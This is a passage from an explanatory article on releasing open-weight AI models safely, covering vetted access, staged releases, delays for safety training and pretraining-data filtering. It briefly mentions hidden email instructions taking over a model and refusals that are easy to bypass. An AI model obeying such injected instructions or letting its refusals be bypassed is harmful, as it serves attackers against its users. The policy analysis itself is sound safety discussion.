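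Instead of releasing weights, a developer could give security teams it has vetted a version with fewer restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for biology, where a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge and let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge. Vetting would have to happen before an attack, since a company under attack can't wait a week for approval. Smaller organizations might never be approved.

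Zuckerberg also compared open models with open-source software, which he said has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws and install the latest version. The comparison works for flaws that hurt the user. If a researcher finds that hidden instructions in an email can take over Muse Spark Open, Meta can publish a corrected version and most users will want it. But if the flaw is that the model's refusals are easy to bypass, publishing a corrected version would not stop attackers, because they would keep the old one.

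### Delaying a release to add safeguards

Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it added safeguards. Meta similarly offered Muse Spark 1.2 only as a closed product for 71 days, and gave it extra safety training before publishing the weights. Both developers made these changes while they could still update every copy of their models.

Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, because while it is still closed the developer can see how people misuse it and adjust the safeguards, or decide not to release the weights. The developer could also let customers retrain the hosted model and watch what they try to do. It would learn much more about what to expect from an open release this way than by monitoring conversations.

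Delaying a release by a few weeks gives a developer time to improve refusals and find common jailbreaks, but usually not to filter the pretraining data and retrain a large model. A developer who wants the more durable protection of filtered data has to plan for an open release before training begins. Meta said in April that it hoped to open future versions of Muse Spark, so it has had time to plan for this with its next base model.

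A delay by one company also does little to stop determined attackers, who can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Kimi K3's weights were already public while Zhipu AI and Meta were working on theirs. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open still protect against careless or impulsive misuse, which is likely to be far more common than planned attacks. Protecting against determined attackers would require similar care from every developer of a leading open model, including those in other countries.
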